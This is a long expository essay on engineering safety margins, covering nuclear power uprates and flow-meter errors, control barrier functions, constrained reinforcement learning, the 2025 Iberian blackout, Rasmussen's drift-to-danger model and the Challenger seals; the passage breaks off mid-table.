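Technicians now test each instrument periodically and compare the setting they find with a band around the intended value. If the setting lies outside the band, they must evaluate the instrument before returning it to service. This applies even when the setting has drifted in the safe direction, since that also suggests the instrument isn't working as expected. It is safer for engineers to overestimate instrument error when they set the allowance below the analytical limit, but to underestimate it when they set the width of the test band, because a wide band could hide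 a faulty instrument.

### Exchanging uncertainty for output

In 2000 the NRC began to let plants run at higher power if they measured that power more accurately. A plant's licence sets its reactor's maximum heat output. Most plants also had to show that their emergency cooling could cope with a major loss of coolant, assuming the reactor had been running at 102% of that maximum. The extra 2% allowed for error in measuring power.

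Nobody seems to have recorded why the allowance was 2%. NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000), the rule that changed it, describes how staff searched the records of the original 1974 rule and found no basis for the figure. In the 1974 text, the allowance was for "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which left unclear whether it covered anything else. The NRC concluded that it covered only the measurement of power. When the NRC asked the public about other relevant uncertainties, nobody named any, but the only commenters were four utilities, the industry's trade association and a company that made the new meters, all of which supported the change.

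Plants calculate a reactor's power mainly from the flow of feedwater, the water that it turns into steam. They traditionally measured this flow with a venturi, a narrowed section of pipe in which the drop in pressure shows how fast the water is moving. Newer ultrasonic meters can be more accurate. Under the 2000 rule, a plant may use a smaller allowance for measurement error if it can justify one, but it may never assume less than 100% of licensed power.

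Suppose a reactor is licensed to produce 1,000 megawatts of heat, and its accident analysis assumes 1,020. If a new meter reduces the measurement uncertainty to 0.5%, the plant can keep the analysis at 1,020 and apply to raise its licensed power to 1,020/1.005, or about 1,015 megawatts. This increase is formally called a measurement uncertainty recapture power uprate. NRC (2007) gives the same example and the same gain of 1.5%.

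Actual gains are similar. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the NRC allowed an increase from 3,951 to 4,016 megawatts of heat, about 1.6%. Duke Energy was able to raise the electrical capacity of a reactor at Catawba, near Charlotte, from 1,167 to 1,187 megawatts, mainly by measuring flow more accurately, according to Power Magazine. Hotte and Zobin report in *Feasibility of Measurement Uncertainty Recapture for CANDU Reactors* that most US nuclear plants have used the method.

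The trade association argued that plants with better meters would be safer because they would be less likely to exceed the power assumed in the analysis. The NRC did not accept that this necessarily follows. Suppose the old meter had a standard uncertainty of 1% and the new one 0.25%. The allowances of 2% and 0.5% are then both twice the uncertainty, so a plant running at its licensed power has a 2.3% chance of exceeding the analysed power with either meter. But with the new meter the reactor normally runs at 1.5% higher power, and an accident would usually begin from that higher level. The NRC estimated that each extra 1% of power would raise the peak temperature of the fuel's metal cladding in such an accident by about 15 degrees Fahrenheit. It thought that raising power might slightly reduce the overall margin of safety, and considered this acceptable if the change was small and controlled.

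### Meters that read low

The bargain depends on the new meter being as accurate as its maker says. One such meter, Crossflow, was sometimes less accurate than claimed. By 2004, 30 US reactors were using it, according to NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004). Thirteen used it to justify a higher licensed power, and the other 17 used it to correct their venturis, which read too high when deposits build up inside them. This fouling is also a bias, but it unintentionally adds margin because the plant runs below its licensed power without its operators knowing. Nuclear Engineering International, in an article promoting Crossflow, put the loss at 0.5% to 3% of output.

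The best-documented failures, at Byron and Braidwood, two Illinois plants with two reactors each, belonged to this second group. The Crossflow meter sends two ultrasonic beams across the pipe and times how long eddies in the water take to travel from one to the other. The eddies are random, so the meter needs many measurements to get a precise average. But plant equipment was also sending pressure pulses through the pipes, according to bulletins from Westinghouse, which sold the meter. The bulletins are attached to King's *Leading Edge Flow Measurement (LEFM) OpE search info* (2006), an email to a colleague at the NRC. The pulses could shift the measured time in one direction, and averaging would not remove the shift. At Byron the meters read low, so the calculated power was too low and the operators raised the real power to compensate.

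Byron's two reactors ran at up to 102.62% and 101.88% of licensed power at times between May 2000 and August 2003. *Licensed Maximum Power Level Exceeded Due to Inaccuracies in Feedwater Ultrasonic Flow* (2004), a report by the plant's owner, Exelon, describes how the company discovered this. At Byron 1, water reaches the steam generators through one main pipe that divides into four. In August 2003, engineers used Crossflow meters on all five pipes to compare the flow in the main pipe with the sum of the flows in the four branches. The two totals should have agreed within 0.70%, but they differed by 1.572%, and the plant cut its power.

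Even this comparison missed some of the error. The first estimate, based on the meter on the main pipe, was that Byron 1 had exceeded its limit by about 1.5%, according to NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 1, 2003* (2003). Exelon then measured the flow independently with a radioactive tracer and found that the main meter also read low, while the old venturis were accurate. This raised the estimate to 2.62%. Braidwood 1 had passed the comparison test in May 2003, but Exelon later reported that it too might have run as much as 1.07% over its limit, according to NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 2, 2004* (2004). Comparing meters of the same type can reveal a bias that differs between them, but not one they share.

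There had been earlier signs. The factor that corrected the venturis should have been nearly constant, but Westinghouse found that it had shifted by up to about 1% between calibrations. Exelon wrote that staff had lacked a questioning attitude and had not used a diagnostic tool that could have identified the noise. Regulators were also slow. According to an internal NRC chronology, one of the agency's branches concluded in January 2003 that the plants were over their limits, seven months before the power reductions began.

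By 2007 the Crossflow meter had led to excess power at six plants, according to NRC's *SRXB Hot Topics* (2007). The owner of Fort Calhoun in Nebraska obtained permission to raise power in January 2004, but had it reversed in May, before using it, because the meter might not be accurate enough (dates from Nuclear Engineering International). In September 2007 the NRC suspended its approval of Crossflow for new uses, partly because the maker assumed laboratory calibrations would hold in a real plant and because nobody was periodically checking the installed meters against a national standard. The NRC also reviewed the rival Caldon meters and found their basis sound.

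These errors did little harm to safety. Westinghouse and Exelon's nuclear fuels group reanalysed possible accidents at Byron at 102.62% of licensed power plus another 2%, and the results still met every criterion. The NRC estimated that an extra 2.62% of power would make the cladding about 40 degrees Fahrenheit hotter in an accident. Experiments since 1974 suggest that the required calculation method overstates the cladding temperature by hundreds of degrees.

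But the plants were safe because of margin elsewhere. Byron 1's greatest excess was larger than the old 2% allowance and would have been about five times a 0.5% allowance. A plant that shrinks its allowance to match a meter's claimed uncertainty has nothing left in that allowance if the claim is wrong. The NRC had already declined to let plants rely on the other margins routinely. When the trade association suggested that a plant with more than 2% uncertainty could offset it against caution elsewhere in the analysis, the NRC refused and said that such a plant could reduce its power while it fixed the problem or redo the whole analysis with realistic assumptions.

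### When the limit is uncertain too

So far the limit has been a known number, as it is in JCGM 106. But OIML notes that in fields such as food safety and environmental protection, it can be hard to know where a limit should be. AI developers have a similar difficulty, since they must estimate both what a model can do and how much ability would be dangerous.

If the limit and the reading are both uncertain, their uncertainties combine as they did for strength and load. Suppose engineers estimate that the vessel fails at 500 degrees, with a standard uncertainty of 6 degrees, and the thermometer's standard uncertainty is still 2 degrees. If the two errors are independent, the uncertainty in the distance is √(6² + 2²), or about 6.3 degrees, and a guard band of twice that puts the highest acceptable reading at about 487 degrees. A perfect thermometer would raise that reading by less than 1 degree,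 while halving the uncertainty about the limit would raise it by more than 5. An owner who wants more output from this vessel should therefore spend money on a more precise estimate of its failure temperature.

Measuring the distance to a limit is usually harder than measuring a temperature. In one of the guide's examples, a drinks can must withstand a pressure of at least 490 kilopascals. Testers pump in water until it bursts, at about 510, and conclude that there is a 99% probability that the can met the requirement before they destroyed it. The owner of the vessel can't test it this way. He can destroy others of the same design, but he then has to assume that his resembles them.

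An error in the limit also behaves like a bias. If the vessel fails at 492 degrees instead of the stated 500, the operator compares every reading with the same wrong number, and taking more readings will not reduce the error. If the manufacturer used that number for a hundred vessels, all hundred owners have 8 degrees less margin than they think.

The nuclear rules had this problem as well. Engineers ultimately want to limit the temperature of the cladding in a loss-of-coolant accident, so they need to calculate how much power is safe. When regulators wrote the 1974 rule, they had few experiments to check that calculation against, so they made it deliberately cautious. At 15 degrees Fahrenheit for each 1% of power, an overestimate of 200 degrees would be equivalent to about 13% of power. This is rough, because the NRC estimated the 15-degree figure for small changes in power, but it is far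 larger than the 2% that plants were measuring carefully. The error was on the safe side, but if the calculation had been 200 degrees too low, plants could have been well past the safe power level even with perfectly accurate flow meters.

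## Stopping before the limit is crossed

An accurate reading helps only if a person or device can act on it in time. A vessel 12 degrees below its temperature limit and heating fast can be in more danger than one 5 degrees below and steady.

### The distance a stop needs

Suppose a burner fault can heat the vessel by up to 2 degrees a second. The automatic cut-off takes 3 seconds to stop the rise, counting the thermometer's lag, the closing of the fuel valve and the heat left in the walls. The thermometer may read up to 4 degrees low, and a disturbance such as a surge in the feed may add up to 2 degrees before the rise stops. (These figures replace the simple 10-degree overshoot in the first example.)

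When the reading reaches the trigger, the true temperature may already be 4 degrees higher. It then climbs 2 × 3 = 6 degrees during the delay, and the disturbance may add 2 more. In general:

stopping distance = speed of approach × delay + measurement error + largest disturbance

Here the distance is 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 degrees, so the trigger can be no higher than 488 degrees. The same calculation applies to a train, a lift or an AI training run, provided someone can measure how fast the system is approaching its limit.

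The speed in the formula has to be the fastest that could plausibly occur. The formula also assumes that the rise stops immediately after the delay. If the heating rate instead falls steadily from 2 degrees a second to zero over the next 4 seconds, the vessel heats up by another 4 degrees. This extra rise is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the rate of slowing, so doubling the speed would quadruple the extra rise to 16 degrees.

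A process that accelerates needs a lower trigger. If a runaway reaction initially heats a vessel by 2 degrees a second and that rate doubles every second, the temperature rises about 20 degrees during the 3-second delay, instead of the 6 degrees it would rise at a constant rate. The trigger then has to be set at about 474 degrees. An engineer who measured the rate only at the start would set it 14 degrees too high.

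The designer has to add the 6 degrees of climb in full, because it happens in every fault at that speed. The other two terms are uncertain, and the largest error will seldom coincide with the largest disturbance. If both terms are random, independent, unbiased and stated at the same confidence level, she can combine them as √(4² + 2²), or about 4.5 degrees, as nuclear engineers do for trip settings. The stopping distance is then 10.5 degrees, and the trigger is 489.5 degrees.

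That extra degree and a half makes the vessel more likely to pass 500. If the 4 and the 2 are each two standard deviations of a normal distribution, the vessel would pass 500 in about 2.3% of full-speed faults with the trigger at 489.5, compared with about 0.4% at 488. The plain sum is also the right choice if one cause could produce both errors, such as a surge of cold feed that sets off a stronger reaction and chills the thermometer.

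The normal operating temperature has to be lower still, because readings fluctuate and each false alarm shuts the plant. Suppose readings vary around the setting with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and the cut-off checks one independent reading a minute. At a setting of 480, it would shut the burner needlessly about 33 times a day. At 476 this would happen twice a day, at 472 about once in three weeks, and at 468 about once in six or seven years. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that readings are normally distributed, and a heavier tail would mean many more false alarms at the lower settings.

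Engineers can also prevent brief spikes from setting off the cut-off by requiring the reading to stay above the trigger for, say, 2 seconds. But this wait is part of the delay, so it adds 4 degrees to the stopping distance.

### Slowing down on the way to the limit

Control engineers can use a control barrier function, which lowers the permitted speed of approach to a limit as the distance to it shrinks. This is more gradual than a trigger, which has no effect until the reading reaches a set value.

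The designer first chooses a function h(x) of the system's state x. It is positive inside the safe region, zero on the limit and negative beyond it. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) calls the region safe if it is "forward invariant", meaning that a system that starts inside it stays inside. In its simplest form, the rule that achieves this is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. If the system approaches as fast as the rule allows, then dh/dt = −αh, and the distance at time t is h(0)e^(−αt). This keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Any slower approach leaves more distance, so a system that starts inside the limit and always obeys the rule cannot cross it.

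If a machine's position x must not exceed 10, its distance to the limit is h = 10 − x. Since h falls as fast as x rises, the rule becomes speed ≤ α(10 − x). The table uses α = 0.5, and its last column allows for a sensor that may read up to 0.5 too low.

| Position reading | Highest speed if the reading is exact | Highest speed if it may be 0.5 too low |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.75 |
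| 8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 9.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.25 (the machine must back away) |

Earlier versions of the method were too strict for work near a limit because they required the distance to the limit never to shrink anywhere in the safe region. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) explains that this keeps the system safe but also turns every level inside the limit into a barrier. A machine that began at 4 could never have gone to 5, whereas the modern rule lets it go to 9.9 as long as it arrives slowly.

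In practice, the rule usually works as a filter on another controller. At each moment, the filter replaces that controller's command with the closest command that satisfies the rule. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) also uses this formulation. If the controller commands a speed of 3 when the machine is at 2, the filter changes nothing. If the machine is at 8, the filter cuts the speed to 1.

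The guarantee depends on several assumptions, including that the filter acts continuously. Suppose it updates the speed only every 3 seconds. When the machine is at 8, the filter permits a speed of 1, so 3 seconds later the machine is at 11, past the limit. To keep the machine inside the limit, the filter must update at intervals no longer than 1/α, which is 2 seconds here.

Disturbances also weaken the guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays inside a larger, relaxed version of the safe region. If a disturbance can add 0.1 to the machine's forward speed, the machine can still be moving at 0.1 when it reaches 10, where it should have stopped. It can then creep on to 10 + 0.1/α, or 10.2, where the filter's backward command balances the push. The designer can allow for this by setting the filter's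 limit to 9.8.

Choosing α is therefore a compromise. With α = 2, the same push would carry the machine only 0.05 too far, but the filter would have to update at least every half second. With α = 0.2, updates every 5 seconds would be enough, but the machine could creep to 10.5. A filter that updates slowly needs more distance from the limit whatever α the designer chooses.

The machine is also unusually easy to control, because the filter can set its speed directly. A car can't change speed at once, so a rule based only on the distance to a wall may require harder braking than the car can manage. One remedy is to define h as the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, v²/2a, where v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration under braking. At 20 metres a second, with brakes that slow the car by 5 metres a second every second, the braking distance is 40 metres, so a car 50 metres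 from the wall has an h of 10. For systems too complicated for such a formula, a computer can simulate a fixed backup manoeuvre from the current state and check that the system would stay safe throughout. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) does this with an estimated state, and subtracts an allowance for estimation error at each moment of the simulated manoeuvre.

In recent years, researchers have worked most on the assumption about measurement error. The filter in the table's last column assumes that the machine is as close to the limit as the reading allows. In more complicated systems, it may not be obvious which of the possible states is worst. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) therefore requires a command that is safe for every state consistent with the measurement. In *Measurement-Robust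 Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Cosner, Singletary and colleagues tried this approach on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera, and reported that it was more robust than the standard method.

All such methods need a bound on the error. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), for example, assumes that the estimate is never more than a distance δ from the truth. That is reasonable for a calibrated thermometer but much harder to justify for a camera and a neural network, whose error in unfamiliar light may be larger than in any test. If the error exceeds δ, the proof no longer applies, although the margin may still help.

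### Planning with a tightened limit

Unlike a barrier function, which uses only the present state, model predictive control plans ahead. It is common in chemical plants. At each step, the controller uses a model to predict the next several steps, finds the most profitable sequence of commands that respects the limits, carries out only the first, and then measures and plans again.

The most profitable plan often runs right at a limit, so any error in the model can push the real system over it. In constraint tightening, designers give the planner a stricter limit than the true one. This is one way to decide how much back-off a process needs.

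Predictions get worse further ahead, so the tightening usually grows with each step. Suppose disturbances can add up to 2 degrees to the vessel every minute. One minute ahead, the planned temperature has to stay below 498 degrees. If errors accumulated uncorrected, it would have to stay below 480 ten minutes ahead, which would waste much of the yield. But the controller will correct errors along the way. If it removes half of the remaining error every minute, the possible error grows as 2, then 2 + 1 = 3, then 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, and never exceeds 4. The planner can use limits of 498, 497 and 496.5 for the first three minutes, and 496 after that.

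If the designer can accept occasional violations, the tightening can be smaller. Suppose the disturbances are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The standard deviation of the accumulated error then never exceeds about 1.15 degrees. Tightening by twice that, 2.3 degrees, keeps the chance of exceeding the limit at any one minute to about 2.3%. Over a day, however, the vessel would probably exceed the limit many times, so this approach suits only limits that a system can cross and recover from.

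Tightening can also cost more than the violations it prevents, as in the antibody plant that Wang and colleagues modelled.

A planner can also fail because it doesn't look far enough ahead. If a car plans only 2 seconds ahead, its plans may all appear safe until it is 50 metres from a wall and needs 80 metres to stop. To prevent this, designers usually require each plan to end in a state from which a simple controller could keep the system safe indefinitely. They also need a fallback, such as shutting off a burner, for when no plan satisfies the limits.

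### When the controller has learned its behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a computer learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trying actions and favouring those that bring more reward. A developer can also define a cost, such as minutes spent above a recommended temperature. The usual constrained version maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost per run at or below a limit d.

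A common training method subtracts a penalty, λ times the cost, from the reward. It raises λ while the average cost is above the limit d and lowers it while the average is below. If running hotter earns more reward, training tends to settle with the average cost at about d, just as the vessel's owner would run it at its limit if only output mattered.

A policy with an average cost of d can still exceed d on individual runs. Suppose the bound is 10 minutes a day above the recommended temperature, and the daily cost is symmetric around 10 with a standard deviation of 4. The policy meets its constraint, yet about half of all days exceed 10 minutes. If the distribution is normal, about 16% exceed 14. To keep 95% of days below 10 minutes, the developer would need an average of about 3.4, which again tightens the limit and would usually reduce reward.

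A policy that never exceeds the temperature on 99 days but spends 1,000 minutes above it on the hundredth also averages 10 minutes a day. It exceeds the bound far less often than the symmetric policy does, but the one day it does may cause serious harm. Developers who are worried about such days can instead bound the average over the worst 5% of runs.

The average works well for a limit that the system must never cross if the developer defines the cost differently. If a run costs 1 when the vessel bursts and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the probability of bursting, and a bound of 0.001 allows one burst in a thousand runs. Showing that the policy meets this bound is difficult. A thousand simulated runs with no burst establish, at 95% confidence, only that the probability is below about 3 in 1,000. Such tests are impractical for a bound of one in a million, and their results are only as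 accurate as the simulator.

A policy may also exceed the limit many times while it is still learning, which matters if it learns on real equipment. A barrier filter between the policy and the machine can protect the machine during and after training. But if the policy gets more reward near the limit, it may learn to choose actions beyond what the filter permits nearly all the time. The machine then runs almost constantly at the edge of what the filter allows, so a half-degree error in the filter affects it almost constantly too, whereas the same error might never matter with a more cautious policy.

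### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power because automatic devices meant to prevent damage made the underlying problem worse. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity grid operators, published its final report in March 2026 and found no single cause. ENTSO-E's press briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the event as the first European blackout caused by overvoltage.

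Voltage on a grid depends largely on reactive power, the part of the flow that moves back and forth every cycle without doing useful work. A surplus raises the voltage. Generators and shunt reactors can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Shunt reactors are large coils that operators connect when the voltage is high.

Spain's main network has a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV). Most of Europe keeps such networks between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain let the voltage rise to 435 kV in some conditions. Its rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Above that level, a generator could disconnect to protect itself. The margin between the highest permitted voltage and the level at which generators could disconnect was therefore 5 kV for some and zero for others.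 In Portugal, where the upper limit was 420 kV, ENTSO-E found no disconnections in the first 20 seconds of the cascade.

Some generators had even less margin than the rules implied. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten disconnections broke the requirements. Some protective relays acted instantly, without waiting for a brief spike to pass, and measured the voltage somewhere other than where the plant joined the grid.

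It matters where a relay measures voltage, because a transformer changes the voltage. Suppose a plant's relay sits behind a transformer whose ratio was chosen when the grid voltage was lower, so the plant's side runs 5% higher relative to its nominal voltage. When the grid is at 418 kV, 4.5% above nominal, the relay measures about 10% above nominal. If it is set to trip at 10%, it would disconnect the plant while the grid voltage was still inside the normal European range.

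The first large disconnection did happen inside that range. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) traces the sequence using the panel's data. During the half hour before the blackout, operators reduced exports and reconnected lines to calm two episodes of oscillation. This worked, but it also raised the voltage. Just after 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. The plants operated at a fixed ratio of reactive to active power, so they also absorbed about 100 megavars less reactive power, which raised the voltage further.

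At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected plants that were supplying 355 megawatts and absorbing 165 megavars. The 400 kV network there was at 417.9 kV. Without that absorption, the voltage rose at other plants, and 19 seconds later plants supplying 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz. Another 928 megawatts followed within about two seconds. By 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe's, and ten seconds later the blackout was complete.

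Each relay that tripped protected its own plant but used up some of its neighbours' margin. Albustami and Taha measure this effect by dividing the rise in voltage that one trip causes at another relay by the distance between that relay's voltage and its trip setting. If the ratio is 1 or more, the second relay reaches its setting too. If losing 100 megavars raised a neighbour's voltage by 2 kV, the Granada trip would raise it by 3.3 kV. A relay with a margin of 15 kV would lose about a fifth of it, while one with a margin of 3 kV would trip and raise the voltage at other relays. This is the accelerating case of the stopping-distance formula, because each step towards the limit makes the next one faster.

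Spain's shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power. At 12:32, operators had about 58% of the reactor capacity connected, having disconnected some reactors when the oscillations lowered the voltage. They had to decide on each reconnection and carry it out manually. The panel concluded that this was too slow for the final 38 seconds, and that only devices that respond automatically to voltage could have limited the rise.

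Automatic emergency plans cut off customers. Engineers had designed these plans for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. Cutting demand helps with that, but it can raise the voltage, and overvoltage was already widespread. The official incident classification scale was also poorly suited to this kind of failure. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, but high voltage counts as a violation only after 30 seconds, according to the section of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

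### A reserve that nobody was checking

The companies still disagree about who was at fault. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, stated in *The SO presents its report* (2025) that the disconnections that started the incident were incorrect and that conventional power stations had not absorbed the reactive power the rules required. According to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), the president of the power companies' association blames Red Eléctrica for running the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (large conventional machines that can help control voltage) and for not correcting a known weakness. The panel did not assign liability.

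Its findings support part of each complaint. Several conventional generators matched their required reactive power in fewer than 75% of samples that morning, so part of the absorption Red Eléctrica was counting on was missing. But Red Eléctrica wrote that its daily calculations always assume every generator complies. It worked out the required values only afterwards, for payments and monthly reports, and did not monitor shortfalls as they happened. The rules set no response time for generators and no financial consequence for falling short. The buffer in the daily plan was therefore larger than the one on the grid, and operators couldn't detect the shortfall in time.

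Overvoltage disconnections had already occurred during steady operation, which EPRI, an electricity research institute, regards as symptoms of a systemic problem with voltage control. The grid had still passed its standard security check that morning, which tests whether it could survive the loss of any single element. Passing this check gives little assurance if losing one element can quickly cause the loss of others.

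### Testing better ways to stop a cascade

Albustami and Taha simulated such cascades on several model power networks. For each of three standard networks, they took the event their method predicted would cause the most further disconnections and changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Further plants disconnected: IEEE 39 | NPCC | GBnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 4 | 17 |
| Relays wait 0.2 seconds before acting | 11 | 3 | 6 |
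| A reactor replaces the absorption of each plant that disconnects | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage | 2 | 0 | 1 |

When the researchers switched off the overvoltage relays, only 3, 1 and 1 plants reached the voltage at which they would have disconnected. Most of the disconnections in the first row were therefore responses to earlier disconnections. Those few plants might be damaged without relays, so the result suggests keeping the relays and giving plants a way to lower the voltage before a relay has to act. In a larger simulation that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, giving plants this ability prevented every plant disconnection.

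The researchers also calculated whether fast corrections could stop each cascade once it had begun. In one NPCC case, 73 megavars of extra absorption prevented all four disconnections. In the worst IEEE 39 case, no correction could stop the cascade, because disconnecting a large customer used up 86% of one plant's margin at once and the rest within 5 milliseconds, while the fastest corrective device needed 20 milliseconds to start. If corrections can't start before the limit is crossed, the only protection is a larger margin beforehand.

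The calculation covered 1 second, and in 6 of the 14 GBnetwork cases it classified as solvable, plants began to disconnect after that second. Planning for 2 seconds prevented these cascades too, but required 1.3 to 2 times as much reactive power.

The method could certify far fewer events as safe when measurements were poor. With exact voltages at every relay, it could certify 122 of 185 possible events across four networks as causing no further disconnections. With a measurement error of 0.2% of nominal voltage, the number fell to 110. It fell to 61 when the method had to calculate relay voltages from measurements on the grid side of each transformer, and to zero without data on the plants' power output. An operator with the poorest data would have to forgo many safe actions or take them without knowing they were safe.

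The researchers have yet to compare these simulations with measurements from a real grid, but the results agree with the panel's main recommendations, which include generators that respond to voltage and automatic switching of shunt reactors. The panel also wants Spain to keep strictly to the European maximum of 420 kV. This would leave a margin of 15 to 20 kV below the levels at which the rules let generators disconnect, up from 5 kV or none. But the Granada transformer tripped at 417.9 kV, so the lower maximum will help only if plant owners also correct the relays that act too early.

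## Why organisations use up their margins, and whether closer operation can be safer

On the morning of the Iberian blackout, the grid had less reserve than the daily plan assumed, although nobody had decided to reduce it. Margins often disappear this way. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, thought the usual cause was people responding sensibly to the ordinary pressures of their jobs. He concluded from this that working close to a known limit may be safer than insisting on a large margin.

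### Rasmussen's model

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictures an organisation moving within a space that has three boundaries. Beyond the first, it goes out of business. Beyond the second, its staff have more work than they will accept. Beyond the third, the boundary of acceptable performance, the work is no longer under control and an accident can happen.

Inside these boundaries people have a lot of freedom, because no set of instructions covers every situation. They keep trying small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas. But managers favour whatever costs less and staff favour whatever takes less effort, and both pressures push the organisation towards the third boundary.

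An organisation can use up a safety margin without anyone deciding to accept more risk. Suppose the operator of a heated vessel has to inspect it for an hour before each start. On a busy day she does only the half of the inspection that seems most important, and nothing goes wrong. After a few months the half-hour inspection is normal. Her manager notices that the vessel now starts earlier and promises customers more output. If she goes back to the full inspection, she will be late every day.

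Safety campaigns counter the pressure to cut costs and effort, but they work only while they continue, because that pressure never stops. Rasmussen therefore expected the struggle for a good "safety culture" never to end.

### Why backup defences decay unseen

Dangerous plants usually have several defences, so that one can fail without an accident. Rasmussen saw a weakness in this arrangement, because neglecting one defence has no visible effect while the others still work. Each person's safe limits also depend on whether other people, perhaps in other companies, have maintained their own defences.

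Suppose a plant has three independent defences, each of which fails 1 time in 100 when needed, and they are needed once a year. An accident happens only if all three fail, so there will be one every million years on average. If two of the defences stop working entirely, there will be one every hundred years. The risk is then 10,000 times higher, but the chance of five years without an accident is still 95%. A manager who judges the plant by its accident record will almost certainly miss the change.

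Something similar happened before the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, when gas escaped from a pesticide plant. Marcus and Nichols report in *On the Edge* that at least seven of the plant's backup systems were out of operation, including a safety valve, the refrigeration system and the flare tower.

Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added equipment to the ship, lorry companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the operator sometimes carried too many passengers, all of which made the ship less stable. The operator had also moved the ship to a route with a different berth, which changed the docking procedure, and had put the crew under time pressure. Each decision saved somebody time or money, but the people making it could not easily see the other decisions. Rasmussen argues that if the crew in such an accident had avoided the mistake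 that set it off, another mistake would very likely have done so later.

This is hard to test, because Rasmussen's cases are all accidents, and a researcher who looks back from an accident will nearly always find neglected defences. Computer simulations of the model reproduce the drift he described, which shows that the mechanism is coherent but not how common it is. Some better evidence comes from a study of 74 American nuclear plants between 1980 and 1985, which Marcus and Nichols summarise. Plants whose owners earned a low return on their assets tended to have a higher number of significant safety events in the following period. This fits the idea that financial pressure uses up margin, although the researchers warn that they had many variables and few plants.

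### Hospitals with no slack

An organisation that uses up its slack may also become less stable. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes a large American hospital where a surgical team finishing a routine operation could not move the patient out of the operating theatre because the recovery room was full. It was full partly because one patient there was waiting for an intensive care bed. The patient in that bed was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was occupied by a man who was ready to go home and whose relative was late to collect him.

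The title is slang from nuclear power. A boiler is manageable while it contains both steam and water, but if it fills completely with water it "goes solid" and suddenly becomes hard to control. Hospital units normally cover for one another. If intensive care is full, for example, the emergency room can keep a patient for a few hours. A hospital goes solid when every unit is full, so that a small delay in one delays them all. This hospital stayed solid for about five weeks.

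In a simple queue, waits grow faster as slack runs out. Suppose patients arrive at random for a single scanner (a Poisson process) and scan times vary randomly around an average of 30 minutes (an exponential distribution). If the scanner is busy a fraction ρ of the time, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average scan time. That is 2 hours at 80% use, 4.5 hours at 90% and 9.5 hours at 95%. Going from 90% to 95% therefore adds more waiting than all the use up to 90%, but the hospital's accounts show only that the scanner is earning back more of its cost.

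In Rasmussen's model, a full hospital is closer to the boundary and also makes larger jumps, so it needs more margin when it has the least.

Staff respond by hiding slack. Cook and Rasmussen report that some claim a free bed is being cleaned, or keep a patient in intensive care until they need the bed for someone else. These hidden buffers help the unit that holds them, but they keep the rest of the hospital full and mislead anyone estimating how much room is left.

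Cook and Rasmussen also add a fourth line to the model, the "marginal boundary". This is a limit that organisations come to agree on, some way short of where they think accidents begin. After a painful, well-publicised accident, organisations usually move this line back towards safety. During long periods without one, the line creeps outwards because people cross it now and then and nothing happens.

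Suppose a vessel fails at 500 degrees and has no automatic cut-off. Its owner starts with an accepted setting of 470 degrees and raises it by 3 degrees after every year without damage. After five years the setting is 485, and an ordinary swing of 15 degrees reaches the limit. He had seen no damage until then, which is why he kept raising the setting.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, produced by a commission chaired by William Rogers, describes how NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol had for years accepted more and more damage to a seal.

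Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel cases. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first, and putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from both. In a 1977 test, Thiokol filled a case with water under pressure and found that the joint opened slightly when it should have closed. The backup ring could then lose contact with the metal. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems. NASA engineers disagreed and called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable" in a 1979 memo, to which the Commission found no reply.

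By December 1982 NASA managers had accepted that the backup ring might not work once the pressure rose. They reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such systems, so in March 1983 officials waived the rule, and the next shuttle flew a week later. Several managers still believed the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

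Meanwhile the first ring had begun to burn. Neither organisation had expected hot gas to touch it at all.

| Flight | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a first ring by 0.053 inches | Did not report it at the top-level review before the next flight |
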